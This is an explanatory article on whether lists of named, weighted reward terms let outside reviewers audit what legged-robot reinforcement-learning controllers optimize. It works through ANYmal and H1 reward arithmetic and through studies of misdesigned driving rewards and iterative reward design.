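# Whether Lists of Named Weighted Reward Terms Make Robot Learning Objectives Auditable

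## How a weighted reward list works and what auditing it would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward over time. Research groups now commonly train walking robots this way, mostly in simulation, where falls don't damage hardware.

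An engineer may want a robot to walk smoothly at a set speed without knocking its thighs against the ground, but the learning algorithm receives those goals only through the reward. For legged robots, the reward is usually written as a list of roughly ten to twenty named terms, each with a weight, and the training software records how much each term contributed. Because the list is short and the names are close to plain English, it is a tempting document for a reviewer, meaning someone who did not write the reward and has to judge from the record what the robot's controller is optimizing.

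### How a simulated robot learns to walk

The standard exercise is velocity tracking, in which the robot must match a commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The simulator draws a new command from time to time. The trained controller, called the policy, is a neural network that reads the robot's sensors and outputs joint commands.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) describe a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The policy takes in 235 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the command, the joint positions and velocities, the policy's own previous action, and a scan of the terrain's height. It outputs twelve numbers, which set a target position for each joint. Each such cycle is one time step and covers 0.02 simulated seconds.

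An episode is one run of the robot, from a starting position until it fails or reaches a time limit, after which the simulator resets it. Modern simulators run thousands of episodes side by side on a graphics processor. NVIDIA (2025), in *Isaac Lab*, describes the framework that Sabatini and colleagues used and credits its predecessor, Isaac Gym, with cutting training times from days to hours. Training in *Bridging the Gap* used 8,192 simulated robots, with 24 time steps each between policy updates and up to 800 updates. That comes to at most about 157 million time steps, or some 36 days of continuous walking.

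The usual learning algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). After each batch of steps it makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, makes the others less likely, and throws the batch away. "Better" here refers to the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Sabatini and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 for PPO. At fifty steps per second, a reward one second in the future counts for about 0.6 of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for about 0.08. The policy therefore has a planning horizon of a few seconds, but a reader can't learn this from the reward list because the discount factor is listed with the learning algorithm's settings.

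Training software distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Isaac Lab's documentation page *omni.isaac.lab.managers* separates a time-out, where the episode has reached its maximum length, from a termination, where the robot has reached an end state such as a fall. The time limit exists only to save computation, so when it ends an episode, the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to collect. After a fall it adds no estimate, and the robot loses every reward it could still have earned.

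### The list and the weighted sum

At each time step the software calculates the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, or for short r = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Each rᵢ is the number that one term's function returns for that step, and wᵢ is the weight on that term. A positive weight rewards the policy for what the term measures, and a negative weight penalizes it. According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg*, each entry in the configuration file has a name, the function to call, the parameters to pass to it (such as a threshold or the set of joints it covers), and the weight. A configuration file can also contain terms with weight zero, which have no effect on training.

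Sabatini and colleagues print a complete list of nine reward terms for two versions of the robot, ANYmal B and ANYmal D. They used the reward functions that others had designed for PPO in Isaac Lab's environments without changing them, so the list is a fair example of ordinary practice.

| Term | What the function returns at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | exp(−error² / 0.5²), where the error is the gap between commanded and actual horizontal velocity, in m/s | 1.0 |
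| Angular velocity tracking | exp(−error² / 0.5²), where the error is the gap between commanded and actual turning rate, in rad/s | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | square of the body's up-and-down velocity | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch velocity | sum of the squares of the body's roll and pitch rates | −0.05 |
| Joint torque | sum of squared torques over the joints | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | sum of squared accelerations over the joints | −0.00000025 |
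| Action rate | sum of squared differences between this step's action and the last one | −0.01 |
| Feet air time | a statistic of how long the feet stay off the ground | 0.125 |
| Undesired contacts | number of body parts, from a chosen set, that touch something with more than a threshold force | −1.0 |

The formulas for eight of the nine terms match those in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the file that contains the framework's common reward functions. The exception is feet air time, which Sabatini and colleagues describe only as a task-specific statistic, with separate versions in the code for four-legged and two-legged robots. For example, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), who also train four-legged robots in Isaac Lab, define theirs in *HORIZON* as each foot's time in the air minus half a second, summed over the feet. With a positive weight, this formula rewards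 steps longer than half a second and penalizes shorter ones.

The weights in the ANYmal list run from 2 down to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, mostly because the quantities they multiply differ in units and size. Squared joint accelerations are much larger numbers than squared body velocities, so a tiny weight does not by itself mean a term is unimportant.

The same paper uses different lists for other robots. The Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2, which are smaller four-legged machines, have eight terms each. The humanoid H1 has thirteen and the humanoid G1 has eighteen, with separate entries for hips, arms, fingers and torso. Bai and colleagues use fourteen. All of these lists have the same format and include two tracking terms with the same exponential shape.

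### The tracking term

The tracking terms define the task. The linear one squares the forward and sideways velocity errors, adds the squares, divides the sum by the square of a parameter called std, and takes the exponential of the negative result. A robot that moves exactly as commanded scores 1. With std at 0.5, an error of 0.1 m/s scores 0.96, 0.25 m/s scores 0.78, 0.5 m/s scores 0.37, and 1 m/s scores 0.02. The std parameter sets the width of this curve, and so how much error the engineer tolerates before the reward falls sharply.

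The value stays between 0 and 1 however badly the robot does, so one very bad step cannot outweigh the rest of the sum, as it could with a plain squared error. But the curve is nearly flat far from the target. Cutting the error from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s raises the value by about 0.02, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s raises it by about 0.16. A small improvement raises the value most where the curve is steepest, at an error of std divided by the square root of two, here 0.35 m/s.

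Codebases use different conventions for the divisor. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide for the legged-robot codebase LeggedGym-Ex, gives an example function that divides the squared error by a setting called tracking_sigma without squaring the setting first. With tracking_sigma and Isaac Lab's std both set to 0.5, the LeggedGym-Ex curve is wider, so an error of 0.5 m/s scores 0.61 there and 0.37 in Isaac Lab. A reviewer comparing two lists has to know which convention each one follows.

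### One step of the reward loop

A short program turns the list into a reward. A set of notes on mjlab, another robot-learning framework built around named terms, reproduces its loop under the title *task layer*. At each time step, the program sets the total to zero and goes through the list, skipping any entry with weight zero. For each remaining entry, it calls the term function with its parameters and multiplies the result by the weight and the length of the time step. It adds the product to the total and to a running sum that it keeps for that term alone. After the last entry, it passes the total to the learning algorithm.

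Suppose ANYmal has a command to walk forward at 1 m/s but is moving at 0.75 m/s, with its body rising at 0.2 m/s. The linear tracking function returns 0.78. The loop multiplies this by the weight of 1.0 and the time step of 0.02 seconds, then adds the result, 0.0156, to the total and to the running sum for linear tracking. The vertical velocity function returns 0.04, which becomes −0.0016 when multiplied by its weight of −2.0 and the time step. The total is now 0.0140, and the loop goes on to the other seven terms.

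The learning algorithm receives only the total. When an episode ends, the software reports each term's running sum to the people monitoring the training, in what is called the per-term episode log, and resets the sums to zero. Some frameworks rescale the sums first. For example, mjlab divides them by the episode's duration. Some can also change the total before the algorithm receives it. LeggedGym-Ex, for example, has an optional setting that raises negative totals to zero.

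### Why weights read as rewards per second

Multiplying by the step length keeps the total reward from depending on how many steps the simulator runs per second. Otherwise, a simulator running at 200 steps per second would give four times as much reward for the same ten seconds of walking as one running at 50. With the step length included, a function that returns 1 at every step, with a weight of 1.0, contributes 1.0 per second at either speed. The weights in the ANYmal list are therefore rates. Perfect tracking of the linear velocity adds 1.0 per second, and perfect tracking of the turning rate adds 0.5. Moving the body up or down at a steady 0.5 m/s subtracts 0.5 per second.

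Isaac Lab's documentation gives the same reason for the scaling: it keeps the terms balanced whatever step length the engineer chooses. mjlab's corresponding page, *Rewards*, states that the expected return per episode is the same at 50 and at 200 steps per second. It also mentions a setting that turns the scaling off. Without scaling, the same list produces rewards fifty times as large at 50 steps per second. Every term grows by the same factor, so the ranking of any two behaviors stays the same, but the meaning of each number in the log changes.

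Reading a weight as a rate per second suits terms that measure a state, such as a velocity error, but not terms that mark an event. The H1 humanoid's termination penalty has a weight of −200, but falling over reduces the reward by only 4, because the function returns 1 for a single time step and Isaac Lab multiplies the weight by the length of that step, 0.02 seconds. A reader could easily mistake the weight for the full penalty. If an engineer shortened the time step to 0.005 seconds without changing the list, the penalty would drop to 1.

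The action-rate term has a similar problem. If the policy moves the joint targets along the same smooth path at 200 steps per second, successive actions are a quarter as far apart, so their squared differences and the penalty per second are a sixteenth as large. Neither of these terms gives the promised equal returns.

The ANYmal list has no termination penalty, but a robot that falls still loses future reward. A robot that tracks its commands perfectly earns up to 1.5 per second from the two tracking terms, or 0.03 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 0.03 per step indefinitely gives a return of 0.03 / (1 − 0.99) = 3. A robot that falls loses whatever part of that 3 it would otherwise have collected, after penalties. To calculate this loss, a reviewer needs the weights, the step length, the discount factor and the termination rule, but the list contains only the weights.

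### What auditing the list would mean

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a living document for each deployed system, so that people outside the development team could read what the system is optimizing. Developers would record the objective, the assumptions behind choosing it, and each later change. Reporting would be voluntary, and the proposal covers reinforcement learning in general, with worked examples that include a chatbot, a game-playing program and traffic control.

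The legal counterpart in the European Union is Annex IV of the AI Act, which requires the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. This duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law already covers. A robot's classification depends on its intended use, or on whether its AI is a safety component of a regulated product, and many walking robots, especially research machines, will fall outside the duty.

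How well a weighted reward list satisfies either request depends on what the reviewer wants to do with it. "Audit" can mean any of three tasks, each harder than the last.

The easiest part of an audit is identification, which means establishing which quantities enter the reward the software computes, in which formula, and with which parameters and weights. A printed list may not be enough even for this. Sabatini and colleagues give no force threshold for undesired contacts and do not name the body parts that count, though Isaac Lab's function needs both. Their appendix also includes each weight in the formula for its term and then multiplies by the weight again in the sum. Taken literally, this would square the weights and turn every penalty into a bonus, since −2.0 squared is +4.0. This is plainly a slip of notation, but confirming that requires Isaac Lab's code, where the functions return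 unweighted values and the reward manager applies each weight once.

It is harder to work out which of two gaits the reward scores higher. Suppose one gait tracks the commanded speed exactly while the body moves up and down at 0.5 m/s, and another keeps the body level but misses the commanded speed by 0.25 m/s. On the ANYmal list, the bouncing gait scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 per second from these two terms and the level gait scores 0.78, so the level gait scores higher overall if all else is equal. But the gaits will usually also differ in torque, joint acceleration and step length, and the list contains no measurements of these. The reviewer therefore needs recordings or estimates of the motion as well as the weights, and also needs the discount factor if the gaits differ in how often the robot falls.

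Prediction is the hardest of the three, and probably what most people have in mind when they ask what a robot "is optimizing". The reviewer has only the list and the settings, without a trained robot, and must say how the robot will move. This is harder than ranking two given gaits because the reviewer must consider every motion the robot is capable of, and training may not find the one with the highest reward.

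In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini and colleagues trained the same robots on the same reward lists with two algorithms, PPO and a modified version of Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses old experience that PPO would discard. The two algorithms reached about the same reward on the four-legged robots, but Soft Actor-Critic reached more on the humanoids, so the same list led to policies that differed at least in how well they scored. They also report that high final rewards did not always go with natural movement, notably on the G1, the robot with the longest list in the paper.

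## Three views of what a reward list tells a reviewer

Researchers disagree about what a reward list is. Developers of training frameworks present it as a breakdown of the reward into parts that a person can read. Researchers who study how reward design goes wrong ask for much more than the list before they consider an objective described. A line of work that began in cognitive science in 2009 treats the reward as a training tool whose content may differ from what the designer wants. None of these researchers set out to explain how an outsider should audit a walking robot, so applying their arguments to a reviewer extends those arguments somewhat.

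### The list as a breakdown of the reward

NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* presents the reward list as part of a manager-based workflow. Observations, rewards, terminations and commands each have their own manager, and an engineer builds an environment by registering small functions with each one. *Isaac Lab* argues that environments built this way stay readable, and that engineers can add or remove a term without touching unrelated code and log the reward from each term separately. The framework includes tested term functions, so a reviewer who has checked one doesn't need to check it again in the next project that uses the same version.

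Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) adopted the same design in *mjlab* after working with MuJoCo Playground, a framework in which each environment is a single block of code. They acknowledge that the managers slow the software down somewhat, but report that environments without them were harder to maintain and extend. They say the per-term sums make it easy to see which terms dominate training. When a calculation returns an invalid number, the software also reports which term produced it.

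LeggedGym-Ex matches each entry in the reward list to a function by name. For an entry called "torques", the software looks for a function called "_reward_torques" and stops with an error if it finds none. A reviewer can therefore find the code behind every entry.

The alternative is to write the whole reward as one function. Isaac Lab supports this as well, and Isaac Lab's *Task Design Workflows* describes the result as a single class that implements the reward, the observations, the resets and everything else in the environment. Written this way, three of the ANYmal terms (linear velocity tracking, vertical velocity and action rate) would look roughly like this:

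```
def reward(robot, command):
    error = (command.vx - robot.vx)**2 + (command.vy - robot.vy)**2
    change = sum((robot.action - robot.last_action)**2)
    return dt * (exp(-error / 0.25) - 2.0 * robot.vz**2 - 0.01 * change)
```

Here dt is the length of the time step. The function returns the same total as the three list entries, so training would be identical, but the reviewer's work would change in four ways.

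A list makes it easier to find a particular part of the reward. To check whether the reward penalizes bouncing, a reviewer can look in the list for an entry about vertical velocity, but in the function they have to recognize that the squared vz is that penalty. This is easy in four lines and harder in a full environment class, where the reward can use values stored by other parts of the code. LAV2's *manager based vs direct rl*, the documentation of a small robotics project, warns that reward logic in such a class "can quietly depend on reset-time caches", which are values saved when an episode restarts. The reviewer then has to read the reset code too.

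An engineer can switch off one term in the list by setting its weight to zero, which leaves the other terms unchanged. Training with and without the term then shows what it does. If the reward is written as one undivided function, the engineer has to edit the formula and check that nothing else used the deleted lines.

Versions of a reward list are easier to compare than versions of a single reward function. If a team halves the action-rate penalty in a list, one number changes next to one name, and a standard file comparison shows it. The function also contains that number, but with no name beside it, and rewriting the function can alter every line without changing the reward.

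The robot in the earlier example, which walks too slowly while its body rises, receives 0.70 per second from the tracking and vertical velocity terms. A second robot tracks the command exactly but bounces at 0.39 m/s, so it receives 1.00 minus 0.30, also 0.70. The undivided function returns 0.70 for both robots, while logging each term separately shows that the first is slow and the second bounces.

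The strongest version of this view is that a reviewer can treat the reward as separate claims about what matters, each with a name, a weight and a training record. But a reviewer may never get such a list, because Isaac Lab offers many of its tasks both with and without one.

### The list as an index to the objective

A configuration entry names the function and its parameters, but a table in a paper usually gives only a name, a weight and perhaps a formula. On the second view, such a table shows the reviewer where to look, like an index in a book, but the objective itself consists of the code, the parameters and the other settings that define the learning problem.

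A reward list also doesn't break down the individual terms. In the LeggedGym-Ex guide, an example term called "base stability" adds a tilt error, a height error and a tenth of a rotation error, then takes the exponential of minus the sum divided by 0.5. A robot that tilts by 13 degrees and is otherwise perfect scores about 0.9, and so does a level robot whose body is 22 cm below its target height of 35 cm, nearly on the ground. The log has only one number for base stability, so a reviewer can't use it to tell these cases apart. Splitting the term into three entries would change the reward, because the exponential of a sum is a product and the list can only add.

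The fullest statement of what a reviewer should have comes from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, who examined published rewards for self-driving cars. They ask authors to publish the full problem specification, which includes four things:

- the reward function
- the conditions that end an episode
- the discount factor
- the length of the time step

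Of the ten papers they studied most closely, only one described all four thoroughly. They had to write to the other papers' authors for the missing details. They suspect that papers with incomplete specifications also have more flaws in their rewards, though they did not test this.

They reason that an objective ranks policies from better to worse, and that two specifications with the same reward list can rank them differently. Suppose one ANYmal gait earns the full 1.5 per second for tracking but ends in a fall after ten seconds, while another earns only 1.2 per second and never falls. With a discount factor of 0.99 and fifty steps per second, the gait that falls has a return of about 2.98 from the start of the episode, against 2.4 for the steady one. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 while keeping the same reward list changes the returns to about 11.8 and 24, so the steady gait ranks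 higher.

Configuration files can mislead a reviewer in another way. In Isaac Lab, an engineer often creates a new task by inheriting an existing configuration and overriding some of its fields. Zakka and colleagues point out that if the engineer misspells a field name, the software creates a new field and keeps the old value in force without raising an error. A reviewer reading the new file could see a weight that training never used. Moving a list between codebases is risky for a similar reason, because the same name and number can stand for different formulas, as with the two conventions for the width of the tracking curve.

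People who hold this view think auditing is possible, because a reviewer with the code, the parameters and the full specification can recompute the reward exactly for any recorded motion. They object to treating the printed list as if it contained all of this information.

### The reward as a training tool

The third view is that even a complete specification describes only the signal the policy learns from. mjlab's documentation describes rewards as "the training signal that shapes policy behavior", rather than as a statement of the robot's goal.

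Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) note in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals find rewarding things such as food, water and exploring that contributed to that success in the past. They therefore separate a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole history, from a reward function, which provides the signal the agent learns from along the way. For a given agent and range of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness, whatever it rewards.

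To see what such a reward looks like, they simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step the agent was not hungry, and drinking itself added nothing. But a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after drinking it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each agent had 75,000 steps to learn and accumulate fitness.

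The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

A reviewer who read the best reward function as a statement of goals would conclude that the designers cared about thirst, which their fitness function does not include. The same reward function gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, which, read literally, is a preference for thirst. Singh and colleagues left such states out of their analysis of the thirst penalty because the agents were rarely in them.

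In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one condition there was no food for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes before there was any food in them, so they could eat as soon as it appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced the gap between the reward and the designer's goal to the agent's limits. Their simulated bird hunted for worms in three corridors, and the designer's goal was simply for it to eat as many as possible. In one version, the bird couldn't see a worm until it reached it. They compared several agents:

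| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Able to track where worms might be, rewarded for eating | 0.1153 |

The best reward found was a weighted sum of two terms, in the same format as the ANYmal list. It gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not recently done in the same place. The larger weight was on behavior the designer had no interest in, yet the bird ate about twelve times as many worms as one moving at random.

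In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Changing the reward helped at intermediate planning depths but stopped helping at eight steps, which was enough to plan a route to any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

Robot policies have such limits. ANYmal's policy plans a few seconds ahead and learns from a tracking reward that is nearly flat far from the target. Someone who holds this view would expect some of its reward terms to be there because they help training. The term for feet air time, for example, may be there for that reason and not because anyone wants long steps.

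*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, applies the same distinction to automated reward design. In the methods it compares, a language model writes reward code, software trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. The paper introduces a benchmark for such methods, called BIRD, and defines their task as finding

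R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))]

R is a candidate reward, A_M is the procedure that trains a policy on that reward in environment M, and F is the fitness, a score for the trained policy. The reward appears in the formula only as an input to training. In the paper's example, a robot arm has to lift a cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. The reward is the sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding, while the fitness is the share of attempts that succeed.

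The paper also tests whether better policies come from rewards closer to each benchmark task's reference reward, which the researchers withheld from the language model. On ten robot-arm tasks, they measured the distance between the reference reward and each method's best reward over five rounds of revision. A distance of 0 means two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. The methods' best rewards were roughly 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference on average. The distance fell significantly in only one of forty combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with the policies' benchmark scores (−0.08).

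This supports the third view within limits. All the rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones, which averaged 0.65, so the result concerns differences among broadly similar rewards. The generated rewards also contained useful information about the task. Of the thirty design choices tested, four clearly helped, and one of these was keeping the version of the policy with the highest return on its own generated reward.

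Knox and colleagues also accept that some terms are there to help training, but they want designers to define these separately from the true reward. The true reward should measure outcomes, while a shaping reward hints at how to achieve them. They recommend reporting the return under both. They object to tuning the true reward until the agent behaves well, because this changes the problem to suit one solution. Singh and colleagues, in contrast, search for a reward in order to fit it to the agent.

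If designers followed Knox and colleagues' advice, a reviewer could audit the part of the list that states the goal. The ANYmal list doesn't separate that part from the rest, so on the third view the reviewer is left to audit the policy's behavior, along with any statement of fitness the designer can provide. BIRD tried auditing behavior on a small scale by having two co-authors rate videos of trained policies.

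### Where the views part

The three views lead to different answers on six questions, each of which matters for identification, ranking or prediction.

| Question | Audit task | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| What can a reader calculate from the list? | Ranking | Whether names, formulas and weights are enough to compare two motions, or whether the reader also needs the full specification |
| Does a term's name match what its code computes? | Identification | Whether shared functions and naming rules make the list reliable, or whether the reviewer has to read the code |
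| Is the weighted sum what training maximizes? | Identification and ranking | How much the discount factor, the terminations and other settings outside the list change the objective |
| Do the weights show how terms trade off? | Ranking | Whether a large weight marks something the designer values, something that helps training, or only a choice of units |
| What do the per-term episode logs show? | Ranking, for motions that training has produced | Whether a term's share of the reward reveals its influence on the policy |
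| What happens with behavior that no term mentions? | Prediction | Whether a reviewer can foresee such behavior from the list, or has to watch the trained robot |

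## What a reader can calculate from the list, and whether readers manage it

The best evidence for the first view comes from research on self-driving cars. Without training any cars, Knox and colleagues calculated the total that other groups' published rewards would give to a few simple drives. Most of the rewards they could test scored a crash above staying parked. A reviewer can do the same arithmetic for a walking robot, given some inputs that the list lacks. It is less clear whether reviewers do this, or do it well.

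### What arithmetic found in published driving rewards

The study covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one the researchers found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten to examine in detail, and developed eight checks for flaws in a reward. For some checks, a reader needs only the list of terms, and looks for hints about how to drive mixed in with measures of the outcome, considerations the designer left out, and terms that count the same thing twice. For others, the reader has to do a calculation, watch a trained policy, or talk to the designer.

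Knox and colleagues learned a good deal just by reading the rewards. They were confident that 13 of the 19 included hints, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for drifting from the center of the lane. One reward penalized every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. A reader of the ANYmal list can likewise see that the joint acceleration and action rate terms overlap, since both penalize jerky movement.

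To apply the preference test, a reviewer chooses two drives that almost anyone would rank the same way, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the preferred drive has the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They added up the rewards without discounting, because they regard discounting in tasks like these as an aid to training rather than part of the task.

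The reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how the calculation works. It gives 1 for each meter of progress toward the goal and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car moves entirely onto the sidewalk, 2 if it moves entirely into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometer route, a car that swerves entirely into the opposite lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h collects 500 for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for the lane change and 0.00002 for maximum collision damage, a penalty equal to the reward for 0.02 millimeters of progress. Its total is about 501, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

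The returns for five of the rewards look like this:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA route, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Following turn commands, 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, since a collision was apparently impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. Only the rewards for the intersection and the crowd gave the parked car the higher return, which is the order people would choose.

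For those two, Knox and colleagues went on to ask how much risk of a crash the reward tolerates. Suppose the car can either stay parked or set off, in which case it arrives with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. At some value of p, the two options have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of each drive. Solving for p gives the indifference point:

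p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

For the intersection reward, p is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. That is roughly five safe crossings for every crash. If driving is any riskier than that, the reward ranks it below staying parked. To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it into a distance:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × path length

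The 0.5 accounts for the drive that ends in a crash halfway through. The intersection reward works out to 0.11 km per collision and the crowd reward to 1.02 km.

A reader can also check these figures. For the crowd reward, the appendix gives a crash return of −515.71, which includes only 500 of the collision penalty. The listed penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in meters per second. At the assumed speed of 1.35 m/s, the penalty is about 2,326 and the return is −2,342. Only a return of −2,342 reproduces the study's value of 0.9617 for p, so the incorrect return in the appendix does not affect the final distance.

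As a human benchmark, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk teenagers by multiplying the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from driving over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest, the crowd reward, would rank driving above staying parked even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the researchers say it should not be judged by real-road standards.

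Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties small. If the penalty is large, a car that is still learning may do best by staying still, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they reply that the penalty needed to discourage crashes depends on how well the car drives, so a weight that suits a car early in training is too low once it drives well. They suggest starting with a small penalty as a training aid and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

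The indifference test also does not show whether training on these rewards produces reckless drivers. The low indifference points show that the rewards rank a reckless driver above a parked car. But in all five rows of the table, arriving safely has the highest return, so a learner that gets good enough at driving does best by not crashing.

The calculations also depended on details that Knox and colleagues had to request from the papers' authors, who could not always supply them. For one highway-driving reward, the first author did not know how many seconds a time step represented and no longer had the length of the route. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second and one kilometer. They expected that different assumptions would not change their qualitative results. That seems right, because the returns for crashing were in the hundreds and the return for staying parked was zero.

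### The same arithmetic on a walking robot

A reviewer of the ANYmal list can calculate the tracking reward for a robot that ignores its command and stands still. If the command is to walk forward at 0.3 m/s, the error is 0.3 m/s and the tracking function returns exp(−0.3² / 0.5²), or exp(−0.36), so the robot still gets about 70% of the maximum tracking reward. If the command is 1 m/s, it gets exp(−4), or about 2%.

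When the command includes no turn, the motionless robot also gets the full 0.5 per second for matching the commanded turning rate. Under the slow command it therefore earns 1.20 per second out of a possible 1.5. Walking perfectly would add at most 0.30 per second, before subtracting the penalties for torque, joint acceleration and the rest. Under the 1 m/s command it would add up to 0.98. So a reviewer can calculate that this reward gives the robot much less reason to obey slow commands than fast ones.

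Other comparisons have results that few people would guess. Under a 1 m/s command, a robot that alternates equally between walking at exactly that speed and standing still averages 0.51 on the tracking term. A robot that walks steadily at 0.59 m/s gets the same score, though an engineer who cares about smooth progress would probably prefer the steady robot.

The arithmetic can also set a price on each term. Take a robot that tracks its command perfectly and let its speed slip by 0.1 m/s. The tracking function falls from 1 to 0.961, so the slip costs 0.039 per second. Dividing by the weights in the ANYmal list shows how much of everything else costs the same:

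| Term | Amount that costs about 0.039 per second |
|---|---|
| Angular velocity tracking | An error of 0.14 rad/s in the turning rate |
| Vertical velocity | The body moving up or down at 0.14 m/s |
| Roll and pitch velocity | A roll rate of 0.89 rad/s, or about 51 degrees per second |
| Joint torque | 3,900 squared newton-meters, or 18 N·m in each of the twelve joints |
| Joint acceleration | 114 rad/s² in each of the twelve joints |
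| Action rate | A change of 0.57 in each of the policy's twelve outputs at every step |
| Undesired contacts | One body part touching something for two steps in every fifty |

These trade-offs hold only near perfect tracking, since the curve is steeper further out. Even so, the table supports the first view, because it turns weights that span seven orders of magnitude into quantities an engineer can picture and object to. An engineer might think 18 N·m per joint is far too much, or too little, to trade for a tenth of a meter per second.

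Feet air time is missing from the table because no gait could make it worth that much. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's reward code, and its four-legged version of the function gives a reward only at the time step when a foot lands. The reward is the time the foot spent in the air minus a threshold. If the ANYmal list uses this version, each landing adds that reward multiplied by 0.125 and by the 0.02-second time step. Four feet can spend a combined total of at most four seconds in the air per second of walking, so the term can contribute at most 0.01 per second on average.

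A torque of 18 N·m in every joint gives a penalty about four times as large as the maximum air-time reward, even though the weight is 0.00001 for torque and 0.125 for air time. A reader who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that air time mattered far more.

Equal weights can mislead too. *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a set of notes on training a humanoid, lists penalties in order of size and explains each with a phrase such as "Vertical bouncing". Tilting and joints near their limits both have a weight of −5, while bouncing has a weight of −2. If these terms use the corresponding Isaac Lab functions, the penalty is 0.15 per second for leaning by 10 degrees, for a single joint 1.7 degrees past its limit, or for bouncing at 0.27 m/s.

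### What a fall costs the H1 humanoid

The H1's termination penalty of −200 takes only 4 off the reward once it is multiplied by the step length. Modulabs's copy of the H1 configuration lists the same penalty weight, and a weight of 1.0 and a std of 0.5 for both the linear and the angular tracking term. A fall therefore cancels the reward from four seconds of perfect linear tracking, or two seconds of perfect tracking on both terms.

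With these numbers, a reader can run Knox and colleagues' tests on a walking robot. Suppose an episode lasts 20 seconds, the command is to walk forward at 1 m/s without turning, and the penalties for movement are small enough to ignore. A robot that walks perfectly to the end collects 40. One that walks perfectly for ten seconds and then falls collects 20 minus 4, or 16. One that stands still the whole time collects 20.4, almost all of it for not turning. The reward passes the preference test because standing still scores higher than falling halfway through.

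Walking and standing still earn the same reward when the robot finishes (20.4 − 16) / (40 − 16), or about 18%, of its runs without falling. Walking earns more above that rate, which is about one finished run for every four or five that end in a fall, or one fall every 14 meters. Under a 0.3 m/s command, standing still earns more, and the break-even rate rises to 75%, or one fall every 21 meters.

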